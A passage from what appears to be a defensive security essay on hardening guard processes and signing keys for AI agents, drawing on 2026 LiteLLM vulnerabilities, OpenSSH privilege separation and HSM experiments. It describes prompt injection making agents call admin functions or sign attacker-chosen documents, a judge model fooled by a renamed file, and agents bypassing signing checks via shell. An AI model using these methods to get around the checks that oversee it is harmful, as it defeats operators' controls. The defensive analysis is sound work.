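After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff told users that their investigation had so far found no way to attack the gateway without logging in. But the flaws behind the first and third listings allowed such attacks, as did a vulnerability that Intruder recorded with a severity of 9.5. In that vulnerability, the login check and the rest of the program could treat the same request as addressed to different functions, so under certain conditions a caller with no account could reach management functions. LiteLLM fixed this in 1.84.0 as well. The March assurance was probably an honest report of what an audit had found in a few days,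 which is a reason to give such assurances little weight.

### Taking over without running code

Several of the 2026 flaws let attackers take over the administrator account without running code in the guard process. In the most direct, CVE-2026-35029, the function for changing the gateway's running configuration didn't check the caller's role, so anyone with a valid key could use it. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Security Update*, credit the security firm Lakera with finding the flaw and say attackers could use it to read files, take over the administrator account or run code.

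An attacker who chose the account could replace the administrator's credentials with their own and lock the administrators out, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. They could then log in through the ordinary website and raise the refund limit or switch off the check on outgoing text. Because the guard's program files would be unchanged, neither a malware scan nor a comparison with the official release would find anything. The only sign would be a changed setting, which might look like an administrator's normal work in the gateway's records.

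Attackers could also log in to the LiteLLM gateway with a stolen password hash. LiteLLM stored passwords as unsalted SHA-256 hashes, and some in readable form. Some of the gateway's functions returned these hashes to any logged-in user, and the login page accepted a hash in place of the password, which hashing is supposed to prevent. Dholakia and Jaffer report that LiteLLM switched to scrypt, a deliberately slow hash with random salts, and removed the hashes from its responses.

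Both of these attacks require a valid key, but the support agent in the refund shop has one. If the agent also had a tool for sending its own web requests, a customer might be able to use prompt injection to make it call the configuration function. That would turn an attack on the model into an attack on the guard, so the two risks are less separate than they appear in a threat model that covers only prompt injection.

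Attackers looked for the configuration flaw. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports that honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, received about 3,900 requests to LiteLLM's administration interface between February and June. About 1,000 of those were for the configuration function. Some of the senders may have been researchers, and the counts don't show how many real gateways were compromised.

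### Old news in October

On 13 October, the security company Check Point published two LiteLLM flaws. One, CVE-2026-35029, had been public since 6 April, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-35029* (2026). SEC Consult's *Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM* describes the same flaw. The other, CVE-2026-59823, is a server-side request forgery flaw that let any user redirect the gateway's outgoing requests to a server of their choice.

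Press reports made the pair sound equally grave, and ITPro called both "critical". The usual scoring system for vulnerabilities runs from 0 to 10 and reserves that word for scores of 9.0 and above. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives 8.7 (high) for the first flaw and 5.3 (medium) for the second. Compared with the other flaws in LiteLLM, they look like this:

| Flaw | Score | What the attacker needed | What the attacker could reach | Evidence of use |
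| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obsidian's chain of three | 9.9 | An ordinary account | Administrator account, then code on the server | Demonstrated by researchers |
| CVE-2026-42208 | 9.3 | Nothing | The gateway's database | Attacks confirmed by CISA |
| CVE-2026-59822 | 8.8 | Nothing | Tools behind the gateway | Attacks confirmed by CISA |
| CVE-2026-42271 | 8.7 | An ordinary account | Commands on the host | Attacks confirmed by CISA |
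| CVE-2026-35029 | 8.7 | An ordinary account | Files, administrator account, code on the server | Attempts on decoy servers |
| CVE-2026-59823 | 5.3 | An ordinary account | Provider keys | Reported by researchers |

The severity scores are a poor guide to what an operator could lose. CVE-2026-59822 scores a tenth of a point higher than CVE-2026-35029, mostly because exploiting it requires no account, although CVE-2026-35029 can give an attacker control of the whole server. The medium score of CVE-2026-59823 does not reflect the value of a provider key. An attacker who changes a request's destination receives the key with the request, without reading the process's memory or becoming an administrator. They can then use the model from anywhere at the owner's expense.

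The advice about which version is safe is also confusing. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Check Point recommends upgrading to 1.83.9, while OSV and LiteLLM list 1.83.0 as the fix for CVE-2026-35029. Version 1.83.9 is probably the first release that fixes both of the flaws Check Point reported. But it lacks the last fix for Obsidian's chain, which came in 1.83.14, and the fix for CVE-2026-59822, which came in 1.84.0.

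### Keys that leave by the front door

LiteLLM fixed an earlier flaw involving redirected requests in version 1.44.8, and researchers disclosed it in September 2024. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports that attackers were still trying to exploit it, mostly with a variant that the patch didn't cover. CVE-2026-59823 came next, followed by CVE-2026-84377, which SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-84377* attributes to incomplete checking of addresses nested deeper inside a request. LiteLLM fixed that flaw in versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2.

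These flaws may keep recurring because customers want to choose where their requests go, so much of the gateway's code handles addresses that callers supply. Any code path that fails to check an address can leak a key. More patches will help, but the gateway will remain exposed to this class of flaw as long as its process attaches a reusable secret to requests whose destination a user can influence.

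Keys can also leak without an attacker's help. In March, LiteLLM disclosed that if a custom check returned the whole request it had been given, the gateway could copy the caller's secret headers into its logs in plain text. Administrators could then read the keys in the spending logs, and anyone with access to the separate system that collects performance traces could read them there. Even if the shop had fully protected its guard process, engineers who use those traces to debug slow requests could have seen the keys.

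### One product's record

LiteLLM appears so often in this record partly because many people use and examine it. ITPro counts 97 million downloads a month. The gateway was also a target for Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for working attacks. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes four complete attack chains that the firm built for the contest but never got to use there. After the March attack, LiteLLM commissioned an audit from Veria Labs and began to pay up to $3,000 for a report of a critical flaw. This scrutiny raises the number of published flaws without making the program less safe. A gateway with no published flaws may be better written, or it may not have been examined.

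For the same reason, these cases don't show how likely a guard process is to be compromised. The 2026 record neither supports nor contradicts the 1% in the calculation for five checks. An estimate would need the number of gateways in use and the number that attackers broke into over some period. A CISA listing shows that attacks happened but not how many victims there were. The number of disclosed flaws doesn't help either, because attackers may have used one flaw in thousands of break-ins and another in none.

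Related products have had similar problems, which suggests that LiteLLM isn't unusual. In August, CISA listed a critical flaw in Langflow, a platform for building agents. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) reports that the flaw, in versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, could let attackers run code without logging in. The September listing that included LiteLLM also contained a command-injection flaw in Kestra, a workflow platform. eSecurity Planet reports that Microsoft and the security firm Wiz have documented attacks on exposed AI gateways. Older kinds of guard are vulnerable too. CISA's June alert on LiteLLM also listed a login flaw in Check Point's Security Gateway, which companies use to inspect ordinary network traffic.

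Some attackers don't have to break in, because they run the gateway. Obsidian warns against unknown relays that resell access to models cheaply, since the operator can log or alter everything that passes through. Obsidian needed three flaws to gain control over an agent's prompts, responses and tool calls, but the operator of such a relay has that control from the first request, and upgrading the relay's software wouldn't remove it.

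## Splitting the guard into separately protected processes

One process can reach LiteLLM's login code, checks and keys, so a flaw in any of that code could expose much of the rest. If a guard is divided into separately protected processes, an attacker who takes over the one that reads customers' messages gets only what that process can reach, and the approval key can be kept in another. Engineers call this privilege separation. Its best-known example is OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote servers.

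### How OpenSSH did it

An SSH server has to parse data from strangers before it identifies them. It also needs superuser rights to check passwords and start sessions for any user. In early versions of OpenSSH, one process did both jobs, so a single parsing error could give a stranger control of the machine. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) divided that process in two.

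In their design, a privileged monitor starts an unprivileged child for each connection, and the child handles all the network data. Until the user has logged in, the child runs under an otherwise unused user ID and has an empty directory as its entire file system. For anything that requires privilege, it sends the monitor a request over a local socket. The monitor accepts only the requests on a short list, which changes as the login proceeds, and shuts down if it receives any other. During the login, for example, the child may request one signature made with the server's private key, but no request returns the key itself.

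Provos and colleagues worked out what five OpenSSH flaws would have given an attacker under this design. Three of them could have given superuser rights to an attacker who had not logged in: an integer overflow in the code that processes packets, an error in the compression library zlib, and a flaw in challenge-response logins. The split would have prevented this. The other two, in the code for channels and for Kerberos tickets, let a logged-in user become superuser. With the split, that user would have kept only their own rights. The zlib flaw is the most relevant to guards, because a guard loads many such libraries and no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found it.

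The change altered about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000. A login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, and a 10 MB transfer took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. OpenSSH's two processes exchange only short messages, so a guard that passes long prompts between processes will add more delay, though probably still little compared with the time a model takes to respond.

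About a third of the code, counting libraries, still ran with privileges, and the split couldn't contain a flaw in that code. OpenSSH's *release 9.8* (2024) fixed one such flaw, a race condition that could let an attacker who hadn't logged in run code as superuser. In lab tests, the attack took six to eight hours of continuous connections to a 32-bit system. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, says the flaw was severe because the server's privileged code ran with full rights and no sandbox.

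OpenSSH release 9.8 removed the option to turn privilege separation off, and *release 10.0* (2025) moved the login code into its own program. Before that, the process that handled logins started with a copy of its parent's memory. *Splitting of sshd binaries in 9.8?* (Miller, 2024) describes a final design in which no process inherits another's memory. Guards can have the same problem if a Python server loads its keys and then forks workers, because each worker starts with a copy of the keys.

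### Step one: out of the agent's process

A guard that runs as a library inside the agent's program shares that program's memory and environment variables. A poisoned plug-in in the agent could read the approval key or replace the check. The operator should therefore start by giving the guard its own process.

Maxwell's Epistemic Guard can run as a library, for agents that are merely unreliable, or as a separate proxy, for agents that an attacker may have misled. The program that runs the agent starts the proxy in place of each tool server, and the proxy starts the real server as a child process. Every call and result passes through the proxy, which signs a receipt recording the call and its outcome. An operator can supply the signing key in an environment variable. To keep the tool server from inheriting the key, the proxy deletes the variables that contain signing secrets from the server's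 environment before starting it.

Maxwell tested this with 40 tool calls, ten for each of four outcomes: the call succeeded, the tool reported an error, the server rejected the arguments, or the server crashed during the call. All 40 receipts passed verification, and no signing key appeared in a tool server's environment.

This small test of one precaution shows that the deletion works and that ordinary errors and crashes don't undo it. If the 40 calls had been independent trials, finding no leaks would still be compatible with a leak rate of up to about 7% (1 − 0.05^(1/40), at 95% confidence). But the same code deletes the same variables each time, so another thousand calls of these four kinds would add little. Maxwell reports no trial in which a tool server tried to read the proxy's memory or its key file, which an attacker would try next.

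Whether such an attempt succeeds depends mostly on user accounts. Maxwell's advice to use a dedicated user or a container when the key is in a file also makes sense for a key in an environment variable, because deleting the variable from the child process's copy leaves the proxy's own copy in place, and other processes under the same user can ordinarily read it.

Maxwell does not cover a compromised kernel, tool servers that lie about their results, or data leaving over the network. The proxy handles only tool servers that run as local child processes. To cover a remote server, an operator has to add a local bridge or go back to the library inside the agent's program.

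### Step two: four parts with different rights

The refund shop's guard now has its own process, but the classifier and the approval key still share it. The shop can divide it into four parts:

| Part | May read | May write | May call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker, which parses and classifies text | Messages, replies and tool calls; classifier files; the document index | Its own temporary files | The decision component; a forwarder to the model provider |
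| Decision component, which approves or refuses tool calls | The proposed call, the worker's answer, the policy | Counters for the rate limit; its log | The signer; the refund server |
| Signer, which tags approved calls | The approval key; calls from the decision component | A log of what it has tagged | Nothing |
| Administration service, on its own network | Policy, users and settings | Policy, users and settings | Nothing that handles customers' requests |

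The worker does the dangerous jobs. It decrypts the agent's connection, parses whatever arrives, and runs the neural network and the document matcher. Any checks that administrators write should run there too, so that hostile code in a check gets only the worker's rights. The worker can't write to the policy, and it holds neither the approval key nor the provider key. The forwarder, another small program, adds the provider key to requests and sends them only to a fixed list of provider addresses. An attacker in the worker can still use the model at the shop's expense, but can't have the key sent to another address.

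Something outside the worker needs to limit its network access. Provos and colleagues acknowledge that their split can't stop a compromised child from opening connections to other machines, and suggest a separate mechanism for that. For the guard, a firewall should block the worker from reaching the cloud provider's metadata server, from which the malware in the March release of LiteLLM requested access tokens.

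The decision component's code should be short enough to read in an afternoon. It doesn't need a neural network or a general web framework. It should receive the worker's answer as one of a few fixed values, such as "clean" or "blocked", because any richer format needs a parser that an attacker could exploit. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which the agent that reads untrusted material can't take high-impact actions. A second agent can take those actions but never sees the material, and ordinary code inserts the first agent's result when the action runs.

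If the worker crashes or doesn't answer in time, the decision component should refuse the call. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to human approval, treating no response as a rejection. This rule lets an attacker who controls the worker stop all refunds by never answering. Provos and colleagues accepted the same weakness and left denial of service out of scope.

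The signer accepts requests only from the decision component. It runs in a separate process so that the approval key stays protected if the decision component's memory is exposed. A hardware security module could do the same job and protect the key better. But the signer tags whatever the decision component sends it, so an attacker who runs code in the decision component can get any refund tagged without seeing the key. The decision component therefore still needs to be kept small.

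Every approval should cover one exact call and work only once. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* ties each credential to a hash of the exact bytes that will run and makes the credential single-use, and its measurements indicate that both properties are necessary. Without the hash, an attacker could get a $140 refund approved and send a larger one. If the approval were reusable, the attacker could send the $140 refund repeatedly.

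The administration service needs its own network because anyone with a valid key could reach LiteLLM's configuration function. If the shop puts its administration service on a network that the support agent and the worker have no route to, a customer who misleads the agent can't make it change the refund limit. LiteLLM's operators can partly achieve this today by blocking untrusted networks from the management interface, which *X41 Advisory X41-2026-001* (Solar Designer, 2026) lists among the workarounds for the flaw in custom checks.

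### What keeps the parts apart

The table of rights is only a plan until something enforces it. The usual choices, from weakest to strongest, are these (the levels are the five degrees of attacker control, from reading memory to physical access):

| Boundary | Attacker it stops | Cost | Common ways it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language sandbox | An administrator (level 2) whose custom check would otherwise run freely in the process (level 3) | Checks can use fewer features of the language | Code finds a way around the restrictions |
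| Separate operating-system user | One who reads the memory of one part (level 1) or runs code in it (level 3) | Messages between processes; some setup | Shared user ID, inherited environment variables, debugging rights |
| Container | The same, with a separate view of files and processes | An image to build and update for each part | Mounted secrets, processes running as root, kernel flaws |
| Virtual machine | Also one who takes over the kernel inside it | More memory; another operating system to patch | Flaws in the hypervisor or the host's kernel |
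| Separate machine | One who controls another part's host (level 4) or can touch it (level 5) | Another server; network delay | Shared administrator accounts or update systems |

None of them stops someone with an administrator account that covers all the parts.

OSV's *LiteLLM has a sandbox escape in custom-code guardrail* (2026) reports that hostile code could escape LiteLLM's language sandbox for custom checks by manipulating Python bytecode (the instructions Python compiles a program into), and then run as root in the default container image. LiteLLM has replaced the sandbox with RestrictedPython, which may hold up better but still runs inside the process it protects. One workaround for the flaw is to run the container as an ordinary user, which wouldn't have stopped the escape but would have limited what the code could do afterwards.

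Separate users protect the parts only if the users really are different. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* page warns that a user's processes can normally examine one another's memory. Yama is an optional module with four settings for this:

- 0: a process may attach to most others under the same user, as a debugger would.
- 1: it may attach only to its own descendants, unless a program names another process as its debugger.
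- 2: only processes with a special administrative right may attach.
- 3: no process may attach, and nobody can change the setting back while the system runs.

Under setting 1, the worker can still read the signer's memory if it starts the signer under its own user. Epistemic Guard's proxy starts the tool servers, so setting 1 stops them from reading the proxy's memory. But the program that runs the agent starts the proxy, and could read the proxy's memory if both run under the same user.

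Secrets commonly leak through inherited environment variables, because one script often loads all the secrets and then starts the parts. The shop could instead use the credential feature of systemd, which starts services on many Linux systems, to give the approval key only to the signer's service.

Containers are a convenient way to separate the processes, but a single setting can undo the separation. Kubernetes, a system for running containers, groups them into pods, and an operator can let the containers in a pod see each other's processes. Kubernetes' *Share Process Namespace between Containers in a Pod* notes that each container can then see passwords in the others' environment variables and reach their files, and that only ordinary Unix permissions protect both. If all the containers run as root, those permissions offer little protection. An operator can undo the separation even more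 simply by mounting one directory of secrets in all four containers.

All the containers on a machine normally share its kernel, too. ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw* reports on GhostLock, a flaw that gives any logged-in user root rights on an unpatched machine. Nebula Security, the firm that found it, says its attack works 97% of the time and also escapes containers. The software that starts containers can also have flaws. In late 2025, a maintainer's notice published by Openwall (2025) disclosed three in runc, one such program, that allowed full breakouts. An attacker could exploit them by starting a container with custom mounts, according to CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025), so they were more useful to someone who could influence a container's configuration than to someone confined to a running container.

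A container still stops an attacker who has no kernel exploit, but the shop has to install kernel patches quickly to keep it effective. Some security firms conclude that containers are no longer a boundary at all. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* quotes one, Depthfirst, which had counted 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. That count is a poor measure of the risk of escape, because many kernel flaws can be exploited only with unusual hardware, settings or rights. The flaw that prompted the article, for instance, requires the right to administer the network, which the worker doesn't need.

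A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attack like GhostLock would give the attacker control of only the worker's virtual machine. In October, however, the researcher Paulos Yibelo published a way to break out of virtual machines. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* explains that the flaw is in the host kernel's network code, which handles packets from the virtual machines. A malformed packet made the host return 32 bytes of its own memory, and Yibelo extended this to run code as root on the host. Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* reports that the memory leak also worked against the production systems of Vercel, a cloud company that had invited such attacks. The attack requires already running code in the virtual machine, but the virtual machine is meant to contain an attacker who can do that.

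The full takeover is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Yibelo ran Firecracker, the program that manages the virtual machines, as root and without its "jailer", a tool that removes most of its privileges. Amazon stated that the flaw didn't affect its own services. Everyone else needs a patched host kernel. The fix reached Linux's main code on 14 October, according to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*, but took longer to reach some distributions. The shop could also block this path by giving the worker's virtual machine no network card and having another program pass it text over a local channel.

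When the worker and the signer run on separate machines, the weak point is whatever those machines share. If both install the same poisoned package, the attacker gets both. The signer should therefore use as few outside libraries as possible, and the shop should update it separately from the worker.

A small organization doesn't need the strongest boundary around every part. Running each of the four parts under its own user account costs almost nothing. After that, I would first pay for a virtual machine for the worker, the part that strangers can send data to. Next, I would put the signer and the decision component on a separate machine, the only option in the table that still protects them if the worker's host is compromised.

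### The $5,000 refund again

Suppose an attacker takes control of the worker by exploiting a flaw in the library that runs the classifier. They want $5,000 for the $140 coffee machine. They can make the classifier return "clean" for any message, but they can't create a tag, because the approval key is in the signer's memory.

Whether this saves the shop depends on how it wrote the decision component. The quickest way to split an existing guard is to leave all five checks in the worker and have the decision component act on the result. Let *W*(*m*) be true if the worker reports that a refund call *m* passed. The rule is then

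approve(*m*) = *W*(*m*)

The attacker sends a call for $5,000 with the answer "clean". The decision component passes it to the signer, the signer tags it, and the refund server pays. The shop loses the money even though the key never left the signer.

To close this gap, the decision component has to compare the amount with the limit itself. Let *L*(*m*) be true if the amount in *m* is at most $200. The rule becomes

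approve(*m*) = *W*(*m*) and *L*(*m*)

An attacker who controls the worker can make *W*(*m*) true for every call, which reduces the rule to *L*(*m*). The $5,000 call still fails, because 5,000 is more than 200 and the worker can change neither number. If the worker submits a lower amount instead, the tag covers only that amount. The worker can still block refunds that the limit would allow, but it can't get a forbidden one approved.

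The comparison must use the amount that the refund server will pay. If a call contains the amount twice, once as 140 and once as 5,000, the decision component may read 140 while the refund server reads 5,000. The decision component can prevent this by extracting the order number and amount, writing a new call from them in a fixed format, and sending only the new call to be tagged. It should also reject negative amounts and any currency other than dollars.

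The attacker can still invent refunds of up to $200, so the rate limit belongs in the decision component as well. With a limit of ten refunds an hour, the 25 refunds needed to reach $5,000 would take at least two hours, which gives the shop a chance to notice. The limit has to apply to the whole shop because callers' keys pass through the worker, and an attacker there could spread the refunds over many callers to stay under a per-caller limit.

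A fixed limit works for refunds because an amount is a number, but confidential text has no such limit. If the worker reports that a reply is clean, the decision component can only check it for passages from the shop's contracts by searching the text, which would bring back the complicated code that the split moved out. The shop could run a second document matcher in another process and require both to agree. The second matcher should use different libraries, or the same malicious message could take over both.

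## Keeping keys where the guard can use but not copy them

After the split, the refund shop's approval key is in the memory of a small signer process, where a memory leak or a crash dump would still let an attacker copy it. The shop can prevent that by moving the key into a device or service that creates signatures but never releases the key. An attacker who controls a program allowed to request signatures can still request them, so the shop has to deal with misuse separately.

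### Copying a key and using it

Suppose an attacker controls the decision component for 40 minutes, and the signer answers five requests a second without any checks of its own. The attacker gets

40 × 60 × 5 = 12,000

forged approvals, and no more once the shop has shut them out. An attacker who has copied the key can carry on from their own computer. At the same rate they would create 432,000 approvals a day until the refund server stops accepting the key.

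Misuse is also easier to trace than theft if the decision component can't alter the signer's log, because that log has an entry for each of the 12,000 requests.

The 12,000 approvals remain useful after the attacker has gone, unless they expire. Each one should contain the time of signing, and the refund server should refuse old ones. The signer has to supply the time, or the attacker could date approvals in advance. In the protocol that Ghosh describes for messages between agents, the signer sets the time, the identifier and a random one-time value, and refuses any message that arrives with these fields filled in. By default, receivers refuse a message if its time differs from their own clock by more than 300 seconds. With the same window, the shop's attacker would have five minutes to use each approval.

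### How a device signs without releasing the key

The device can be a hardware security module (HSM) or a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that many computers already contain. Programs can use both through PKCS#11, a standard interface for such devices. For the refund shop, it would work like this:

1. During setup, the device generates a key pair. The refund server gets the public key, and the private key stays in the device.
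2. The signer process logs in to the device with a PIN and asks for the key by name.
3. The device returns a handle, a number that refers to the key during this session and contains no part of it.
4. The signer sends the handle and the refund call.
5. The device computes the signature and returns only that.

An attacker who reads the signer's memory now finds a handle, which is useless outside the session, and perhaps the PIN, which is useful only to someone who can reach the device. An attacker who controls the host can use the key but can't copy it unless they defeat the hardware. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) add that an operator can import an existing key and forbid its export, but the guarantee is strongest for a key created in the device. An imported key may have older copies elsewhere.

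A key service, usually run by a cloud provider, offers the same operations over a network. The caller proves its identity with a credential, which an attacker may be able to copy and use from another machine. The shop should keep that credential short-lived and, if the service allows it, restrict requests to the signer's network. Some services can also require hardware proof of which code the caller is running.

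Key services are easy to confuse with secret stores, which hand the secret over.

TPMs are cheap but slow. The Infineon chip that Sambrook and Sovio tested took about 341 milliseconds per RSA signature. An attacker with sole use of that chip could get about three signatures a second, or roughly 7,000 in 40 minutes. The same limit would slow a busy deployment. When 20 agents used the chip at once, 67 of 100 signing calls failed because the agents' five-minute sessions expired while they waited. A deployment with that much traffic needs an HSM or a key service.

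### A valid request for the wrong signature

None of these devices interprets the data it signs. If the signer process sends a $5,000 refund over a valid session, the device signs it just as it would sign one for $140. Whoever controls the session can therefore use the device as a signing oracle.

Security engineers call the underlying problem a confused deputy, which is a program manipulated into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. If an agent may call a signing tool, an attacker may be able to do this with just a prompt injection, without breaking into anything.

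Sambrook and Sovio, who work on hardware security at Huawei, measured how often injected text could make an agent sign a document chosen by an attacker. They gave agents access to a keystore through MCP and switched off every check in front of it. The injected text came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools. The agent signed the attacker's document in 18 of 108 runs, and the key did not leave the keystore in any of them.

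### Five layers, one of them in the device

To stop such misuse, Sambrook and Sovio built five layers of protection:

1. Only agents that the operator has registered can reach the keystore.
2. Each conversation gets its own session, with a fixed copy of the user's request, an expiry time and a quota of signatures (15 in the tests).
3. Fixed rules check which tools the agent may use and whether it has exceeded its quota. If the operator registered a document's hash before the agent read anything, the document to be signed must have that hash.
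4. A language model judges whether the request matches what the user asked for. A person must approve doubtful requests, requests that follow the reading of outside material, and requests without a registered hash.
5. The device signs.

The main experiment combined three signing tasks with four attacker goals, for 12 scenarios. Two goals were to get the agent to sign the wrong document, one was to get it to sign something before starting its task, and one was to get it to read out the private key. Three models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) each ran every scenario four times with the protection and four times without, for 144 runs in each condition. The operator had registered the right document's hash in advance. Attacks succeeded in 26 of the unprotected runs (18.1%) and in none of the runs with all five layers, where the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends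 to 2.6%.

That bound covers all 144 runs, including many in which the model would probably have ignored the attack even without the layers. Judging by the unprotected runs, only about 26 really tested the layers. Zero successes in 26 would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 13%. But the hash comparison gives the same answer every time, so for the wrong-document attacks the code is better evidence than the count.

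The attempts to steal the key are weaker evidence because the protected runs had no key file to read, while in the unprotected runs the agent had access to a folder containing one. The keystore was also SoftHSM, which imitates an HSM in software and offers no resistance to tampering. The system passed its functional tests with a real TPM, but Sambrook and Sovio didn't repeat the attacks with the TPM in place.

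The judge model in layer 4 was weak. It reliably caught a substitute document with an unrelated name, but it blocked the substitute in none of 60 trials when the attacker named it `contract_v2_final_approved.txt` in place of `contract.txt`. Sambrook and Sovio conclude that their guarantee must never depend on the judge. Without a registered hash, the guarantee depends on the person in layer 4. Nobody was there to answer in those tests, so the system blocked each request when it timed out. The tests therefore show that the system refers requests to a person, but not that a busy person would notice the wrong document.

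All of these results assume that the program enforcing the layers is intact. Layers 1 to 4 depend on an ordinary Python program on the host. The judge model runs in a separate process, but the same program requests its verdict and acts on it. Only layer 5 is in the device. Sambrook and Sovio treat the agent and its tool servers as hostile and the Python program as trusted.

An attacker who runs code in that program already has an open session with the device. They couldn't copy the key from a real device, but they can send it any document and skip the registration, the quota, the hash comparison, the judge and the person, so five layers protect no better than one against this attacker. They could also remove the traces, because the program keeps the audit record in an ordinary log with no protection against tampering.

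An agent can bypass the first four layers without breaking in. One line of configuration lets OpenSSH use the device directly, so that a developer's `git commit` produces a signature. An agent that can run shell commands on the same machine can do the same. Sambrook and Sovio therefore tell operators to give people and agents separate keys and to keep that configuration off machines that agents can reach.

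### Conditions inside the signer

The refund shop can fix this by checking the important conditions in the signer, on the far side of the boundary. This works only if the signer can read what it signs, and it cannot read the amount from a hash or a finished block of bytes. It should instead accept a typed request with an order number and an amount in cents, check both, and compose the approval itself.

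Here is the most that an attacker in the decision component could get in 40 minutes, at five requests a second:

| What the signer checks | Approvals | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 12,000 | $60 million at $5,000 each |
| The amount is at most $200 | 12,000 | $2.4 million |
| The same, and at most ten approvals in any hour | 10 | $2,000 |

The rate limit provides most of the protection. But an attacker can use up the hour's ten approvals and leave real customers without refunds, so the shop should set the limit well above its normal traffic and raise an alarm when the signer reaches it.

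The signer has to store its count where the decision component can't reset it. An attacker who controls the signer's host could restore an old copy of the file that holds the count. TPMs can keep counters that only go up, which prevents this if the signing rule also runs somewhere the attacker can't change it.

Ordinary HSMs don't check refund conditions before signing. Some models can run their owner's code, so a shop with one of those can have the device check the conditions itself. Otherwise the signer process checks them, and it should be the only program that has the device's PIN. An attacker who takes over that process can again issue 12,000 approvals, but still doesn't get a copy of the key.

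Ghosh's signer enforces several such conditions. It signs messages only in the calling agent's name, refuses agents an operator has suspended, and records each message it signs. When a person grants an agent some authority, the signer limits the grant to 24 hours. These conditions restrict an attacker who misuses the signer, but not one who has stolen its key. The thief can write any expiry date into a grant, because the receiver cannot tell how long the grant was meant to last.

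### One key for each job

The damage from a stolen key depends on how many purposes the key serves. In version 0.1 of Ghosh's protocol, one key signs the agents' messages, the grants of authority, and the checkpoints that summarise the log. Ghosh states that a thief who obtains this key can therefore forge all three. With forged checkpoints, the thief can also supply log records to support a forged message.

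The protocol puts different labels in the signed data for messages and grants, and checkpoints have their own format. This prevents an attacker from passing off a real signature on a message as one on a grant, but someone who steals the key can sign any label. Outside witnesses protect checkpoints better, because a receiver can require independent parties to sign each checkpoint too, and they sign only if it fits the history they have already seen. Messages and grants have no such second signature. Ghosh lists a separate key for messages and grants, and a schedule for replacing keys, as open items for the next draft.

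In the refund shop, one key should sign refund approvals and nothing else. If the guard also signs log entries or administrators' sessions, each of those needs its own key, and the refund server should accept only the approval key. LiteLLM, by contrast, uses its master key for several purposes.

The approvals should also use digital signatures instead of HMAC tags, so that only the signer, and not the refund server, needs a device. Signatures may be the only option the hardware supports anyway. The PKCS#11 library for Sambrook and Sovio's TPM offered only key pairs and could not store a shared secret.

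BioFirewall, the screen for genome-editing plans, signs a "passport" for each plan with a development key that it generates at installation and keeps in its own process. Ali and colleagues therefore claim no protection against someone inside that process. The signed part of each passport includes a marker showing that a development key was used, so a recipient can refuse the passport, but the software leaves that refusal to whoever deploys it. Someone who has the key can presumably sign a passport without the marker, so the marker protects more against careless deployment than against theft.

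For real use, Ali and colleagues call for a key kept outside the screening process, in an HSM or a managed secret store. They also require a separate signing service, verification by a party that cannot sign, and a written procedure for replacing and revoking keys. They have built none of this. Their wording could lead implementers to have the screening process fetch the key from the secret store, which would put the key back inside that process, so the separate signing service is essential. Requiring a verifier that cannot sign also means giving up HMAC, which uses the same key to sign and verify.

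### Five keys from one seed

Several keys give no more protection than one if an attacker can get them all in the same place. Maxwell's Epistemic Guard derives its five key pairs from a master seed *s* with HKDF, a standard function for turning one secret into several. In outline, each private key is

*k*ᵢ = HKDF(*s*, labelᵢ)

where the label names the kind of source that the key is for. HKDF works in one direction, so someone who has only *k*₁ can't compute *s* or *k*₂. But the labels are in the published source code, so *s* is the only secret an attacker needs.

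Deleting the seed after startup doesn't help much if the five keys stay in the same process, because the attacker can copy them directly. Let *p* be the probability that an attacker reads that process's memory during a year. The probability of losing all five keys is then *p*, the same as the probability of losing one. If five separate processes held one key each, and each was broken into independently with probability *p*, the chance of losing all five would be *p*⁵. With *p* at 1%, that is 1 in 10 billion instead of 1 in 100. Real break-ins are not independent, for the reasons that apply to stacked checks, but using five keys reduces the risk of losing them all only if they are held in separate processes.

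Derived keys can still be separate if the operator derives them on another machine, gives each program only its own key, and keeps the seed offline or in a device. Epistemic Guard's proxy can take its signing key directly, so the operator doesn't have to give it the seed. Keys in an HSM also need to be separated. If one PIN opens all of them, an attacker who controls a session opened with it can use every key, even though they can't copy any.

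### Why provider keys are harder

An approval key never has to leave its device, because the refund server only needs signatures. But the gateway sends the provider key itself with each request, as a password, and the model provider compares it with its records. This kind of credential is called a bearer token, because anyone who bears it can use it. Some component must therefore hold the key in plain text when sending it. An HSM can store the provider key in encrypted form, but when it decrypts the key on request, it outputs the secret that the shop wanted to protect.

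The simplest way to let the guard use the provider key without copying it is to have the divided guard's forwarder keep the key away from the worker. This kind of program is called a credential broker. The broker has to see the whole request to add the key, so it can also read customers' messages and is part of the trusted computing base for their confidentiality. An attacker who breaks into the broker gets the key, so it is worth making the key short-lived.

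Workload identity does this. Here the broker uses an identity that its platform already gives it, in these steps:

1. The cloud provider or Kubernetes cluster gives the broker a signed identity token that is valid for a short time.
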